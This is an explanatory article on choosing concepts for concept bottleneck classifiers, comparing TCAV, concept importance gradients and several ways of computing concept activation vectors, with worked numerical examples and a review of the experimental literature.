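# Ranking candidate concepts by importance with TCAV and concept importance gradients

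## What a concept bottleneck is and why its concepts must be chosen

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts whether an input has each of a short list of named properties, called concepts, such as "striped" for an image or "financial terms" for a news article. It then picks a class from those predictions alone, so a reader can see which concepts produced a decision and correct any that the model got wrong. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Most work since then has been on images; work on text began later and there is less of it.

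The builders of a concept bottleneck have to choose its concepts. There are usually far more candidates than a reader could follow, so builders rank them. Two scores for ranking them are TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), introduced in 2018, and concept importance gradients (CIG), introduced in 2025 as Concept Integrated Gradients. Both measure how strongly the outputs of an ordinary trained classifier respond to a concept.

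### Embedding, head, logit and gradient

Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into business, sport and technology. A language model converts each article into an embedding, a fixed-length list of typically several hundred numbers. A single number in the list may not mean anything to a person, but articles on similar topics tend to have similar embeddings.

A much smaller part of the network, the head, turns the embedding into one raw score for each class, called a logit. In the simplest case the head is linear: it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the products. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the logit of class $k$ in this case, which in slightly simpler notation is

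$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

where $h(x)$ is the embedding of article $x$, $w_k$ the list of weights for the class and $b_k$ a constant. A last step (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

In a simplified example with a two-number embedding, an article about a chipmaker's quarterly results might have the embedding (2, 1). The weights are (1.5, −0.5) for business, (−1, 0.5) for sport and (0.5, 1) for technology, and all constants are zero. The logits are then 2.5, −1.5 and 2, which give probabilities of about 62% for business, 1% for sport and 37% for technology, so the classifier labels the article as business.

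The gradient of a logit gives, for each number in the embedding, the rate at which the logit changes when that number shifts slightly. The gradient of the business logit here is (1.5, −0.5), so raising the first number by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.15, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. With a linear head, these rates are the weights. If the head has further layers between the embedding and the logits, the rates can differ from one article to the next.

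### Concepts as sets of examples

To connect a named property, such as "contains financial terms", with a list of unlabeled numbers, one collects some articles that contain financial terms and some that do not. Yeh and colleagues call these positive and negative examples. They are the concept's only definition, so the concept will mean whatever separates the two sets. If the positive articles all happen to come from one newspaper, the concept may partly mean that newspaper's house style.

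In CUB, the best-known data set in the field, what a concept means depends on how it was labelled. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled by a single crowd worker for attributes such as leg colour. Koh's group replaced those labels with a majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species carry identical concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. The voted labels can mark a leg colour as present in a photograph where the legs aren't visible. The same concept name can therefore describe either the photograph or the species.

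Once the classifier has turned both sets of examples into embeddings, one can also find the concept activation vector, a direction that points from the articles without the concept towards those with it.

Older methods that mark the important words explain one prediction at a time. For the chipmaker article, they might give high weights to "shares" and "quarter". Yeh and colleagues object that pixel weights only express which parts of one particular image matter. Word weights are similarly hard to combine into an account of what the classifier responds to in business articles in general, because the next article may say "dividend" and the one after that "rate cut". A concept groups these terms under one name, and a score for the concept can then average or count over all the articles in the class.

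Averaging over a class hides exceptions. A classifier may rely on financial terms in nine business articles out of ten and recognise the tenth by its company names. Choosing a bottleneck still requires the class-wide view, because the same list of concepts has to be used for every article. The finished bottleneck then explains individual predictions in terms of those concepts.

### The bottleneck itself

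A concept bottleneck model puts a layer of concept predictions between the embedding and the classes. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, sets out the standard form, which for a bottleneck that passes on probabilities amounts to

$$c(x) = \sigma\big(W h(x) + b\big), \qquad f(x) = V c(x) + v$$

Each row of the matrix $W$ computes a raw score for one concept from the embedding. The function $\sigma$ maps each score to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the concept is present. The matrix $V$ turns these few probabilities into class logits. Designers usually make $V$ sparse by pushing most of its entries to zero, so that each class depends on a handful of concepts that a person can identify.

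In the news case, the concept layer might give the chipmaker article 0.9 for "financial terms", 0.02 for "match results" and 0.6 for "consumer devices". If business has weight 3 on the first concept, −2 on the second and 0 on the third, its logit is 2.66. If technology has a single non-zero weight, 2 on "consumer devices", its logit is 1.2, so the model chooses business. A reader who finds no financial terms in the article can set the 0.9 to 0. The business logit then falls to −0.04, and the model chooses technology instead. Researchers call this correction an intervention, and being able to make it is a large part of the design's appeal.

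A soft bottleneck passes on a concept score such as 0.9 unchanged, while a hard bottleneck passes on only a yes or a no.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a simple concept bottleneck model that sorts e-mails into legitimate and fraudulent. They kept a pretrained encoder fixed, trained one small linear-style classifier (a support vector machine) per concept on its embeddings, and put a logistic regression on top. With only six concepts, among them "time pressure" and "reply request", the model reached 92.3% accuracy on test e-mails. CT-CBM, a method for text from *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025), also starts from a trained model, in this case a working classifier, and turns it into a bottleneck. It then makes sense to ask which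 concepts the original classifier depends on.

Papers disagree on how much accuracy a model loses by predicting through concepts. On the CUB bird dataset, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports between 64% and 71% accuracy for standard bottlenecks, against 91.9% for a model trained on the species labels alone. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports 70% to 74% for its bottlenecks on the same dataset but only 73% for its unrestricted classifier, so it finds hardly any loss. The bottlenecks do about equally well in both papers, but the comparison models differ, so a reported "gap to the black box" means little unless the reader knows which black box was used.

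### Three ways to get the list wrong

The candidate bank is the full set of concepts from which a builder chooses. Experts may write it, a language model may propose it, or an algorithm may extract it from the network's activations. Choosing by trial and error is impractical because a bank of 100 candidates contains about 17 trillion sets of ten, and each set would need its own trained bottleneck.

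A list with too few concepts is under-complete, and the model loses accuracy because the concepts can't distinguish all the classes. Alshami and colleagues report an extreme example in PartImageNet, an image set with 40 concepts for 158 classes. The concepts are coarse body and object parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true value of every concept gets only about 12% of the images right, while their unrestricted network gets 77%. Better concept detectors could not close that gap, because the missing information is not in the list.

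Yeh and colleagues give an artificial example in which the label is 1 when an odd number of $m$ independent coin flips come up heads. Someone who knows all $m$ results knows the label, but someone who knows only $m-1$ of them can only guess. Each coin therefore looks worthless on its own, although together the coins are sufficient to determine the label. A ranking cannot detect this because it scores candidates one at a time. Real concepts are rarely this extreme, but the value of a concept does depend on which others are already in the list.

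The opposite fault is an over-complete list, with more concepts than the decision needs. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes wrong when a bottleneck draws on thousands of concepts: several entries duplicate one another, one idea splits into fragments, and a person who wants to correct the model no longer knows which entry to change. The extra concepts often don't improve accuracy. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic and so close to the running case, a linear classifier over 31,477 automatically extracted features reached 90.4% accuracy. The bottleneck selected in *AnyBottle* reached the same accuracy with about 94 features of the same kind.

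Even 94 concepts are a lot to read. Bogani and colleagues limited their bottleneck to six to avoid overloading its users, then tested it on 705 participants in two studies. In the e-mail study, participants without help classified 76% of the messages correctly. Those who saw only the model's verdict got 81%, and those who also saw the six concepts got 83%, which is not a reliable improvement over the verdict alone. The concepts did seem to help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict, though the difference was only just statistically significant. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends partly on whether people can easily identify the concepts. A readable explanation therefore needs a short list of concepts, but keeping the list short doesn't ensure that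 it will be useful.

The third fault is harder to notice: a list may have the right length and sensible names, yet contain concepts that the model cannot detect. Suppose "sarcasm" is on the list but the embedding contains no information about it. A detector trained on that embedding will still output a number, probably by picking up the phrasing of opinion pages, and the explanation will still include "sarcasm". Saralajew and colleagues checked for this kind of failure in a concept embedding model, a variant of the bottleneck that represents each concept by a vector. When they blurred the part of the bird to which a concept refers, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random patch, although the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Task accuracy does not reveal the fault either, since *Clarity* (2026) reports that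 sparse bottlenecks can keep it high while many of the concepts they display are wrong.

### Leakage

Concept detection can also go wrong in a way that makes the model look better. This happens through leakage, when the concept predictions carry information about the label that isn't part of the concepts. A soft bottleneck can leak because 0.90 and 0.93 both mean "has financial terms", but the small difference between them can carry a hint about the class. On PartImageNet, Alshami and colleagues found that hard bottlenecks reached 9% to 10% accuracy, about what the true concept values can support, while soft bottlenecks with the same 40 concepts reached 71% to 75%.

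Researchers disagree about whether leakage should be eliminated. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model is more useful if it fills the gaps by other means, provided it still responds properly when a person corrects a concept. With 22 concepts on CUB, such a model reached 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a non-leaky one. That is a fair argument about which model to deploy. But for someone choosing concepts, leakage makes the most obvious test unreliable, which is to build the bottleneck and measure its accuracy. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), ordinary bottlenecks gained accuracy on a standard image task even from meaningless concepts generated at random.

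So before building the bottleneck, a builder needs evidence of whether the classifier depends on each candidate concept and whether a simple detector can find that concept in the classifier's embedding. Either can be true without the other. The embedding may clearly record whether an article uses British spelling, even if that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions for any class. A classifier may also respond strongly to a shift in the direction labelled "financial terms", even if that direction is a poor guide to which articles contain them.

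## Turning a concept into a direction in the network

To test whether a classifier depends on a concept such as "financial terms", TCAV and CIG both represent the concept as a direction in embedding space, called a concept activation vector (CAV). Several methods can produce a CAV from the same examples, and their directions can differ enough to reverse the test's result.

### The assumption that a concept is a direction

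Using a CAV means assuming that the network represents the concept linearly, which combines two assumptions. The first is that articles with financial terms lie further along some direction than articles without them. An article's position along the direction is the dot product of its embedding with the direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The second assumption is that adding financial terms to an article shifts its embedding along that same direction, whatever else the article is about. The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the embedding, and most of the disagreement between methods comes from this difference.

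Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They defend the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction by citing earlier work in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions in a network's activations. Bhan and colleagues assign each candidate concept in CT-CBM a single vector, appealing to the "linear representation hypothesis", a version of the same idea for language models.

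*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reviews the mixed evidence on whether each concept has its own number in the embedding. Individual numbers often track recognisable concepts, but some studies found them no easier to interpret than random directions. A space with 700 dimensions has only 700 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. A network could therefore use directions to store many more concepts than it has numbers, though the concepts would overlap somewhat. The overlap can be large for related concepts. Kim and colleagues note that the CAVs for brown hair and black hair are often far from perpendicular, so a step towards one is partly a step towards the other. Some concepts may not correspond to any single direction.

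The methods always return a direction. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV, so a CAV is not evidence that the network represents the concept.

### The normal of a linear classifier

In the original method, an analyst collects examples of the concept and a set of random examples, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. Each example $i$ has an embedding $h_i$ and a label $t_i$, which is $+1$ if the example has the concept and $-1$ if it does not. The classifier computes $v \cdot h_i + b$ and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. The CAV is the vector $v$, which is perpendicular to the boundary where the result is zero and points to the side with the concept.

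Classifiers differ in what they minimise during training. A linear support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice for CAVs, solves

$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ 1 - t_i (v \cdot h_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert$$

An example adds nothing to the sum if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with some margin to spare. The direction therefore depends on the examples that are close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The second term penalises long vectors, and the analyst sets its strength, $\lambda$. Logistic regression instead maximises the probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels:

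$$\max_{v,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(t_i (v \cdot h_i + b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function that turns raw scores into probabilities in the bottleneck, and every example has some influence.

Both methods have a problem when the embedding has many more dimensions than there are examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained logistic regressions for 148 object concepts, such as "dog" and "building", on the activations of an image network, with 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. All 148 classifiers separated their training images perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best solution, because making $v$ longer always improves the fit a little. The resulting direction therefore depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent approaches the SVM's direction, while Adam produces noticeably different weights. The same images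 and formula can thus give different CAVs under different software settings.

### The difference of means, SignalCAV and FastCAV

A simpler method averages the embeddings of the examples with the concept, averages those without it, and subtracts:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$$

It involves no training and has no settings to choose.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrived at this vector by turning the classifier's task around. A classifier predicts the label from the embedding, whereas they predict each number in the embedding from the label, using one simple regression per number. The slopes of these regressions form the CAV:

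$$v_{\text{signal}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

They call it a pattern-CAV, and it also goes by the name SignalCAV. The formula also works for concepts that come in degrees. For yes/no concepts it reduces to the difference of means, as a short calculation shows. Let $t$ be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let $p$ be the share of examples that have it. The overall average embedding is $p\,\bar h_+ + (1-p)\,\bar h_-$. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

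$$\operatorname{cov}(h,t) = p\,\bar h_+ - p\big(p\,\bar h_+ + (1-p)\,\bar h_-\big) = p(1-p)\,(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$$

A yes/no label coded as 1 or 0 has variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing the covariance between the activations and the label by this variance gives $\bar h_+ - \bar h_-$. Coding the label as $+1$ or $-1$ instead gives a vector half as long that points the same way.

FastCAV, from Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, starts at the average of all the examples and points towards the average of those with the concept:

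$$v_{\text{fast}} = \bar h_+ - \bar h = (1-p)\,(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$$

This is again the difference of means, multiplied by a constant. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) worked out the relation between the two methods in *Concept Activation Vectors* and confirmed that they classify equally well. So for a yes/no concept, SignalCAV, FastCAV and the difference of means all give vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. Length does not affect whether a step along the direction raises or lowers a class output, but it affects any score that uses the size of the change, unless the analyst first rescales every CAV to length one.

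### Why a classifier and a mean difference disagree

In the two-number embedding from the news example, a builder might want to know whether financial terms push articles towards the technology class, whose weights are (0.5, 1). Articles with financial terms are on average one unit higher on the first number and no different on the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both grow with article length.

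If the embeddings in each group follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the linear classifier that separates the groups best points along

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This formula is Fisher's linear discriminant. It gives the second number a negative weight, although that number is on average the same with and without financial terms. The second number is useful because it indicates how long the article is, and therefore how much of the first number comes from length. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes most of that influence. Subtracting the full second number would remove all of it, but would also add more of the second number's own random variation. The gap between the two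 groups' averages remains 1, while the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. If half the articles have financial terms, a detector using the first number alone is right about 69% of the time, and one using the corrected combination is right about 80% of the time.

The sensitivity of the technology logit is the dot product of the class weights with each direction:

$$(0.5,\ 1)\cdot(1,\ 0) = +0.5 \qquad\qquad (0.5,\ 1)\cdot(1,\ -0.8) = -0.3$$

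With the same network, articles and labels, financial terms appear to push articles towards technology when the direction comes from the mean difference, but away from it when the direction comes from the best classifier.

The negative result comes entirely from the correction for length. A step along (1, −0.8) lowers the second number, which has a large weight in the technology logit, but articles with financial terms do not have lower second numbers. The mean difference is the better guide here to what happens to the output when the concept appears. Its +0.5 is exactly how much higher the technology logit is, on average, in articles with financial terms.

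*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes the general case, in which an embedding $h$ is the sum of a signal $\alpha s$ and a distractor $\beta d$. Here $s$ is the concept's direction, $\alpha$ is its strength, and the distractor is unrelated to the concept. A good detector $v$ satisfies $v \cdot s = 1$ and $v \cdot d = 0$, so that $v \cdot h = \alpha$. Because $v$ must be perpendicular to $d$, it cannot point along $s$ unless $s$ is also perpendicular to $d$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses terms from brain-imaging research, calling the classifier's vector a filter and the mean difference a pattern.

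Ridge regression, a third type of linear classifier, gives a continuous range of directions between the two. It fits the labels by least squares and adds a penalty on the squared length of $v$. In the news example, a penalty of strength $\lambda$, measured on the same scale as the variances, gives the direction $(1+\lambda,\ -0.8)$. With no penalty this is the best separator, and as the penalty grows it turns towards the mean difference, as Schnoor and colleagues show for ridge regression in general. The technology sensitivity changes sign at $\lambda = 0.6$, so an analyst would report that financial terms count against technology with a penalty of 0.5 but in favour of it with a penalty of 0.7.

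The direction also depends on the units of the embedding. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one coordinate of the embedding by ten multiplies that coordinate of the mean difference by ten, but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by ten. If both vectors were (1, 1), they become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are almost perpendicular. The classifier's predictions stay the same, so the change in direction can't be detected from its accuracy.

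### Which direction is closer to the concept

Pahde's group tested the two kinds of direction in image networks, using images where they could control the concept. They stamped dates on some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could subtract one embedding from the other to find the direction in which the concept moved it. The mean difference was closer to this true direction than the SVM's direction was, in every convolutional layer of the network they examined and on all three data sets. The SVM separated the embeddings with the concept from those without it better, as the theory predicts.

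The choice also affected the TCAV score, the share of a class's inputs for which a step along the CAV raises the class output. In the bird experiment, the networks had to rely on the defining body part because all the other parts were random. Mean differences gave the strongest possible score in all three networks, while classifier directions did so in only one and understated the dependence in the other two. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also favours the mean difference. Its results on Waterbirds, photographs whose backgrounds are misleading clues to the type of bird, improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter to the pattern.

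The gap between the two directions varies widely across real networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on eight large image networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random images at a time. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.81 and 0.90 in the seven networks where the SVMs finished within four days. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports far lower similarity for 150 linear classifiers, trained on the internal states of two language models to tell states it calls "recovering" from states it calls "failed". The median similarity between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, whereas the pattern and the mean difference were almost identical, at 0.99.

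The amount of data per dimension probably explains much of this gap. The image embeddings had between 100,000 and two million numbers, and 120 examples are too few for a classifier to learn how so many numbers vary together. Most examples then lie on or inside the SVM's margin and help determine its direction, so the direction resembles an average. Schmalwasser's group found that between 52% and 88% of the concept images, and at least 79% of the random ones, helped determine the direction. They also tried Fisher's formula, which needs an estimate of the full covariance matrix. It detected concepts less accurately than FastCAV in most of the networks, and in one its accuracy was 63%, compared with 97% for FastCAV. The language models' states have only a few thousand numbers, so their correlations are easier to learn and cancel. A text classifier with several hundred numbers per embedding and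 thousands of labelled articles should be more like the language models, so the choice of method should matter more for text than the image results suggest.

Even a large difference in direction may not change the conclusions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" on all 1,000 classes of an image network, using several kinds of CAV. Every kind gave higher scores for dog breeds, around 70%, and most of the differences between methods were a small constant shift. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) also reports that the methods tend towards similar directions as the number of random examples grows. A reversal like the one in the news example requires a class with a large weight on whatever the classifier is cancelling. That can happen, but the experiments do not show that it happens often.

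### How stable a CAV is

A different draw of random examples gives a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They derive the same rate for SVMs and for the difference of means. To test this, they drew between 10 and 300 random examples, computed 50 CAVs at each size and repeated the procedure ten times. The variance, summed over the vector's entries, fell roughly as predicted for images, tables of census data, film reviews, and models that combine images with text. Ten times as many examples cut the variance to about a tenth, which makes the typical error about three times smaller. For a given amount of computing time, the difference of means was the most stable method.

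This result treats the concept examples as fixed. If they are a sample too, they contribute their own error, and more random examples do nothing to reduce it. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the mean difference as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_{\text{mean}}) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the embeddings with and without the concept, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of examples. Suppose the two matrices are equal and there are 50 examples of each kind. Raising the number of random examples from 50 to 5,000 then removes only about half the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a standard collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples, so in practice the concept examples often set the limit.

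SVM directions vary more than mean differences. Schmalwasser's group recomputed CAVs for the same concept against 30 different sets of random images. Depending on the network, the average similarity between directions was 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV and 0.22 to 0.45 for SVMs. Part of the SVMs' variation came from randomness in the training algorithm. Changing the random images altered an SVM's direction more than replacing the SVM with FastCAV did. FastCAV was also about 46 times faster on average and recognised the concept about as accurately.

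SignalCAV's greater stability carries over to the TCAV scores. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) computed TCAV scores with 30 CAVs per concept for 13 combinations of network and data set. SignalCAV gave a lower standard deviation than an SVM in 11 of them. In a language model that classifies online comments as toxic, the standard deviation was 0.162 with SVMs and 0.000 with SignalCAV. In one network for skin-lesion images, it fell from 0.268 to 0.111. Both exceptions involved a synthetic data set of geometric shapes. Aslam and colleagues explain that SignalCAV varies less from one sample to the next because it averages over all the examples, whereas an SVM's boundary is determined by the examples nearest to it.

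A stable direction can still be the wrong one. Aslam's group suspects that SignalCAV gives a poorer direction than an SVM on ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes. A stable direction also does not guarantee a stable TCAV score, because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and sensitivities close to zero can switch sign after even a tiny change in the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using one large random sample for a stable direction, but averaging over several smaller samples for a stable TCAV score.

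### What the examples without the concept contribute

More data cannot correct a poor choice of comparison examples. On average, the mean difference equals the true mean with the concept minus the true mean without it, so the comparison examples influence the direction as much as the concept examples do. Suppose that articles with financial terms have an average embedding of (2, 1) and that other articles average (1, 1). The mean difference is (1, 0), and the technology sensitivity is +0.5, as before. If the builder instead uses only sports reports for comparison, and these average (1, 2), the mean difference becomes (1, −1) and the sensitivity becomes −0.5. Both calculations are correct, but the first direction describes how articles with financial terms differ from news in general, while the second describes how they differ from sports reports.

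Kim and colleagues use this effect deliberately in their relative CAVs. To isolate stripes, they compare striped textures with dotted and meshed ones instead of random photographs, which removes what textures have in common. Most studies, though, use whatever comparison set is convenient. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs computed for the same concept from different data sets could have low similarity.

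Schnoor and colleagues tested the worst case on an image classifier with ten classes. They chose in advance whether each of three classes should appear to respond positively or negatively to a concept, then searched for a manipulated CAV that would produce those signs for as many images as possible. Two different sets of chosen signs led to clearly different distributions of sensitivities for the same classifier. A published score is therefore hard to check unless the comparison examples are published with it. The attack works on the network's internal activations, however, and does not show that choosing ordinary photographs could produce the same effect.

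Even with a fair comparison set, a CAV can reflect things that tend to occur with the concept, because they also separate the two groups. Lysnæs-Larsen's group measured how large this effect might be. They trained a classifier to recognise, say, horses, and ran it on images without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one. They then trained a second classifier with those 50 images as its positive examples. Across 148 concepts, these second classifiers recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones, even though none of their positive examples contained it. The average similarity between the two directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which usually appear in the same kind of room. The researchers' visualisations suggest that the classifiers had picked up roads for cars, and grass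 and hay for horses.

A mean difference does not solve this. In the same study, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could rarely tell visualisations made with mean differences apart from those made with classifiers. A mean difference leaves out variation unrelated to the concept, such as article length in the news example. But if articles with financial terms also mention more company names, the average shift includes the company names. For images, the group got better directions by training on masks that mark where the object is. Without masks or something similar, whoever builds the direction has to choose comparison examples that share the concept's usual surroundings, such as articles that mention companies but contain no financial terms.

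### The choice in CT-CBM

CT-CBM uses the difference of means. For each candidate concept, Bhan and colleagues average the embeddings of the training texts that have the concept and subtract the average embedding of those that do not. They say they chose this method because earlier work had found that it best balances accuracy in detecting concepts against the amount of computation required. The amount of computation matters because every concept in the candidate bank needs its own direction.

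Using the whole training set also avoids the randomness of drawing a comparison sample. The direction then describes how texts with the concept differ from the rest of that corpus, including any associations the corpus contains. In CT-CBM, a small language model supplies the concept labels, and it will make mistakes. Random mistakes shorten the mean difference without changing its direction, but if the model systematically labels texts with company names as containing financial terms, the direction shifts towards company names.

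Experiments by Pahde and colleagues support the mean difference for a second reason, which Bhan and colleagues do not give. The mean difference follows the shift that the concept produces in the embedding, which is what a score for the concept's importance requires. For the bottleneck itself, however, Pahde and colleagues suggest that classifier directions may be better, because a bottleneck has to recognise whether a concept is present. CT-CBM uses the same vector to measure a concept's importance and to check whether the concept can be detected in the embedding. In the news example, using the mean difference for both would mean accepting a detector that is right 69% of the time when 80% is possible. A builder can avoid this by using the mean difference to score importance and training a separate classifier to test detection.

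## TCAV, the share of inputs pushed towards a class

A concept's TCAV score for a class is the share of that class's inputs for which a small step along the concept's direction raises the class's logit.

### From a direction to a score

Kim and colleagues first rescale the CAV to length one, so that a step of a given size covers the same distance for every concept. They then take an input $x$ from class $k$, move its embedding $h(x)$ a short distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV $v$, and compare the class's logit before and after. Dividing the change by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ shrink towards zero gives the conceptual sensitivity:

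$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $g_k$ is the function the head uses to compute the logit of class $k$ from an embedding. The limit is a directional derivative, equal to the dot product of the logit's gradient with the CAV. Scoring a large bank of candidate concepts therefore takes little compute, because each input needs only one gradient per class, and each additional concept adds only a dot product.

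With a linear head, every article has the same gradient and so the same sensitivity. Suppose instead that the news classifier's head has another layer, and that five business articles have sensitivities to "financial terms" of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −2. A step of 0.1 along the CAV then raises the business logit by 0.001 to 0.003 in four articles and lowers it by about 0.2 in the fifth.

The TCAV score keeps only the signs. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs that belong to class $k$,

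$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in X_k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of } x \in X_k}$$

The TCAV score for the five articles is 4/5, or 0.8, even though their average sensitivity is −0.386, because four of the sensitivities are small and positive and the fifth is large and negative. The score alone would look like good evidence that financial terms push articles towards business. Kim and colleagues point out that the score ignores the size of the sensitivities and that a different measure could include it.

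A score near 1 means the concept's direction raises the logit for almost all of the class's inputs, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A score near 0 can mean either that the direction lowers the logit for almost all inputs or that the logit doesn't respond at all, because a sensitivity of exactly zero doesn't count as positive.

### Testing against chance

Because any two sets of examples produce a CAV, a high score can be an accident of the random examples. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the CAV and its score many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random examples each time. They drop the concept if a two-sided t-test finds no significant difference between the average score and 0.5. In one layer of an image network, this test removed "dotted", which had received a high score for the class "zebra".

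TCAV scores average 0.5 when both sets of examples come from the same random pool, so that there is no concept to find. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV, which turns every positive sensitivity into a negative one and a score of 0.9 into 0.1. Both orders are equally likely, so the high and low scores balance. Individual random CAVs can still score far from 0.5, and if all the inputs have similar gradients, most random CAVs will score close to 0 or 1.

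The code that Kim and colleagues released instead tests whether the concept's scores differ from those of random CAVs. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library Captum, likewise defines two random concepts alongside "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". Comparing a concept's scores with random ones accounts for how much random scores vary, and it remains valid when their average isn't 0.5. However, the comparison needs enough runs, and the example in the released code's instructions uses two random runs.

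Either test can show only that a score is not a product of the random examples. With 500 runs, even a tiny difference from 0.5 becomes statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

De la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, trained three networks to predict from drone images whether stoneflies and caddisflies, two groups of aquatic insects, are present at a site. They then computed TCAV scores for 15 landscape concepts, such as "hedgerow" and "road". All 90 scores differed significantly from 0.5, including those of a network that they considered too inaccurate to be reliable. A builder therefore can't expect this test to remove weak candidates.

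A large candidate bank adds the opposite problem of false positives. Kim and colleagues halve the usual significance threshold to 0.025 to allow for two hypotheses. But testing 100 concepts against four classes takes 400 tests, so about ten would come out significant at that threshold even if no concept had any effect.

### The experiments of 2018

To check the score, Kim and colleagues needed an independent measure of what a network relied on. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of this data set that differed in how often the caption was wrong. In one version, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in a fixed share of the pictures. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network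 on pictures without captions, where only a network that used the picture would still do well.

All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in all of them. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate when captions were removed, and their scores for the picture concept were higher. These results support the score in a simple case, where two competing concepts are easy to tell apart. Accuracy without captions also shows only whether a network can recognise the class from the picture alone, which is not quite the same as how heavily it relies on the picture when a caption is present.

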